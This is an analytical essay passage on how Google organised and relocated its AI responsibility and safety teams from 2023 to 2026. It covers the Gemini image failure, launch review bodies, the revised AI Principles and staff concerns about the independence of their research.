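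People close to the project told Solana that the Gemini team had received a warning about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, someone had found the problem in time and Google launched anyway, much as it had launched Bard after two reviewers recommended blocking it. The evidence is weaker than for Bard, because the claim rests on anonymous sources in a single hostile article, and Solana did not say who gave or received the warning.

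None of these sources shows which team tuned the feature or who approved the launch. Raghavan wrote only that "we" had tuned it while building it into Gemini, which suggests the app's developers rather than the makers of Imagen 2. Google broke up Responsible Innovation only weeks before the launch. It may have reviewed the feature before the team split, or Trust and Safety may have reviewed it afterward. Without the dates of the reviews or the reviewers' names, there is no basis for saying that the old team missed the error or would have caught it.

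### The return of images of people

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on February 26 that images of people might be back within a few weeks, but their return took six months. On August 28, 2024, Google announced that they would return over the following days with a newer model, Imagen 3. They would be available to paying subscribers and business customers, at first only in English. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company had made technical improvements and used better sets of test prompts, red teaming and "clear product principles". Gemini would still not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google did not explain how the new version handled historical prompts or who had approved it.

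Free users waited longer. Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that some free accounts began to be able to generate images of people in February 2025, a year after the pause.

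## The transfers of April 2024 and the move out of DeepMind in 2026

In April 2023, a month after opening Bard to the public, Google merged its two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The Ethical AI team had started in Google Brain, while DeepMind was the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. The new division, Google DeepMind, would build the company's most capable models, but it did not include Croak's Responsible AI group. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that responsible AI would remain in Google Research, along with subjects such as algorithms, quantum computing and health.

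Google Research now reported to James Manyika, who already ran the company's Technology and Society teams. Dean, Croak's boss in 2021, became chief scientist. Pichai called this an "elevated role", but Fortune (2023) cited two unnamed people who said Dean was leaving management. For the next year, the Responsible AI group and the developers of Gemini worked in different divisions under different executives.

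Google DeepMind had its own safety evaluators. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper from the division, describes impact assessments that staff made of models in development, before the launch of Gemini. Staff used these assessments to decide which risks to test for.

### Closer to the models

Pichai ended the separation on April 18, 2024, two months after the Gemini image failure. In a note to employees that Google published, he wrote that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing. He said both moves would make accountability clearer and strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

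The transfer was a small part of a larger reorganization meant to make Google faster, and Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024) covered it that way. All the teams building large models would work in Google DeepMind, and product divisions would get their models from a single place. Pichai did not include responsible AI in his list of what Google Research would still do, although the 2023 announcement had included it. In his note, he gave no headcount, did not mention Croak, and did not say whether the teams could delay a model.

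Still, there was a good case for the move. In 2022, by Lemoine's account, the group had to persuade each product team separately. If those teams' products all used the same models, correcting a model could improve all the products at once, and the researchers would have to persuade only one division.

They could also get involved earlier. Working alongside the developers, they could ask for changes to the training data, and not only for a filter, a warning or a delay once the product was finished. The DeepMind paper says foresight is best left to interdisciplinary teams that understand both what is new in a system and how technology causes harm in society. Such teams need to know what the developers are building.

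But moving the teams closer to the models would not necessarily have prevented the image failure. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the image feature while building it into the Gemini app, so at least part of the fault arose after the underlying model's developers had handed it over. The note's other measures, standardized launch requirements and more red teaming, were better suited to that kind of error.

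The move made the researchers less independent. They now worked in a division whose chief executive, Hassabis, was also responsible for releasing Gemini models to compete with OpenAI. An evaluator who finds a serious problem makes work for colleagues and may delay a launch that the boss wants. This can influence the research even if nobody orders a cover-up, because managers decide what to study, who gets promoted and which findings go to senior executives.

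A reviewer's independence depends at least as much on whether a manager can change the findings, and on who reads them, as on distance from the developers. Gennai's team worked outside the product divisions in 2023, but she still removed her reviewers' recommendation to block Bard.

### Who approves a model

By 2026 the power to approve a model's release was also in Google DeepMind. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the division's own Launch Review forum approves model releases, while products that use the models go through central risk reviews and other forums. The report's list of governance bodies does not include the Advanced Technology Review Council, which used to settle the hardest cases. It does include an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, but that body only gives advice, mostly on long-term questions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,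 means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.)

For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. Staff at these organizations do not depend on a Google manager for promotion, but Google decides what access they get.

Google also followed through on red teaming, at least in volume. One specialist team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, or about seven a week. Without a figure for 2023, any growth since then can't be measured, and the total doesn't show how often an exercise led Google to change or postpone a launch.

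Outsiders sometimes had to take Google's word that it had tested a model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025 without a safety report, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being open about its risk assessments. The tests may have been thorough, but nobody outside Google could use them to judge the decision to launch.

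### The revised AI Principles

In February 2025 Google also changed the standard that reviewers were supposed to apply. The 2018 AI Principles had listed applications that the company would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The revision replaced that list with a promise of human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. The 2026 progress report describes the change only as an update "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", and says that the Principles still guide launch reviews.

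The 2018 text included weapons in a list of banned uses, so a reviewer could object to a proposed weapon by pointing to the list. The new text makes only a general commitment, so the reviewer has to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit or that the oversight is inadequate, and an executive can weigh those things differently. People could still argue under a ban about what counts as a weapon, but the reviewer would start from a stronger position.

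The revision probably made little difference to chatbots. Neither Bard's false answers nor Gemini's pictures of historical figures came close to a use the old list banned. The revision matters more for sales to armed forces and police, which were mainly the responsibility of Google Cloud's reviewers.

### The move to global affairs

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (messages to staff: Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, took over the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026) linked the restructuring to delayed models and a string of departures in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Neither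 his message nor Hassabis's mentioned the responsibility teams.

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The Journal had seen an internal email and message board discussions. Blueprint for Free Speech, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, summarized the report in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the transfer in early September, as part of a wider reorganization.

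These accounts appeared before the 2026 move, so they record what the staff expected, not what happened. They also do not establish that the 90 people were those who had come from Google Research in 2024. Google DeepMind already had evaluators before the 2024 transfer, and the Responsible AI group was better known for work on fairness than on weapons.

The team's work mattered to decisions about releasing models. Google's safety framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm if the company added no safeguards. The framework covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of users. Manipulation is close to the team's psychological research, and the methods for studying it are still unsettled. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called research on manipulation as a severe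 risk "nascent" and its own assessment "exploratory".

Team members feared that they would lose access to what Gemini's developers were doing and would therefore struggle to ask the right research questions. For example, if a psychologist heard during development that a chatbot would have access to users' email and photos, they could study in advance whether people come to trust it too much, instead of having to study the effects on the public after launch.

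The staff also feared that their research would become less independent. The transfer separated them from the managers whose models they tested, which is usually thought to make reviewers more independent, but it also put them under global affairs, which has its own interest in the results. A finding that a Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon would be awkward for colleagues trying to persuade legislators that Google needs no new rules. Walker, as president of global affairs, had already urged executives to "get in line" behind faster AI launches after ChatGPT appeared.

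Some team members were alarmed enough to ask to move to research teams that would stay in Google DeepMind, but Google refused. It may have wanted to keep the team whole, since the most worried members may also have been some of its best testers. Still, the refusals suggest that people who knew the work well valued being close to the models more than Google now did.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety programs. "Many teams across Google work on AI safety and responsibility," it told the Journal, and bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The first claim is fair because other safety researchers were staying in Google DeepMind. The second is plausible. Trust and Safety was already part of global affairs in January 2024, according to the article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.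 If it still was, the move put people who study chatbots' effects in the same division as people who write and enforce product rules, so a finding about emotional dependence might become a rule sooner.

That answers a different worry from the one the staff had raised. In 2024 Google moved researchers to be near the models, and in 2026 it moved a team away from them to be near other responsibility teams. Both kinds of closeness are useful, and each move gave up some of one for the other, but Google mentioned only the gain each time. By Google's 2024 reasoning, the 90 people were already in the right place, and in its quoted reply the company did not explain what had changed. It also did not say how they would keep their access to developers, or what part they would play in the Launch Review forum, which belonged to the division they were leaving. The Gemini app was staying in that division,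 so the team would be further from Google's main chatbot as well as from the models behind it.

Google went on publishing tests of the same dangers. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on harmful manipulation, each with a section on independent external testing. The report came out so soon after the planned transfer that staff may have done much of the work, or at least designed it, while the team was still in Google DeepMind. A model developed entirely after the move would be a better test of whether the team had kept its access.

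Employees may find it hard to tell the public if it has not. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that many staff at Google DeepMind in London had signed agreements not to disparage the company, often as a condition of being hired. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. It is unclear whether Google would enforce the agreements, or legally could, but one employee said their purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The Post's sources did not say whether anyone on the responsibility team had signed one. The objections to the September transfer became public only because the Journal obtained internal messages.
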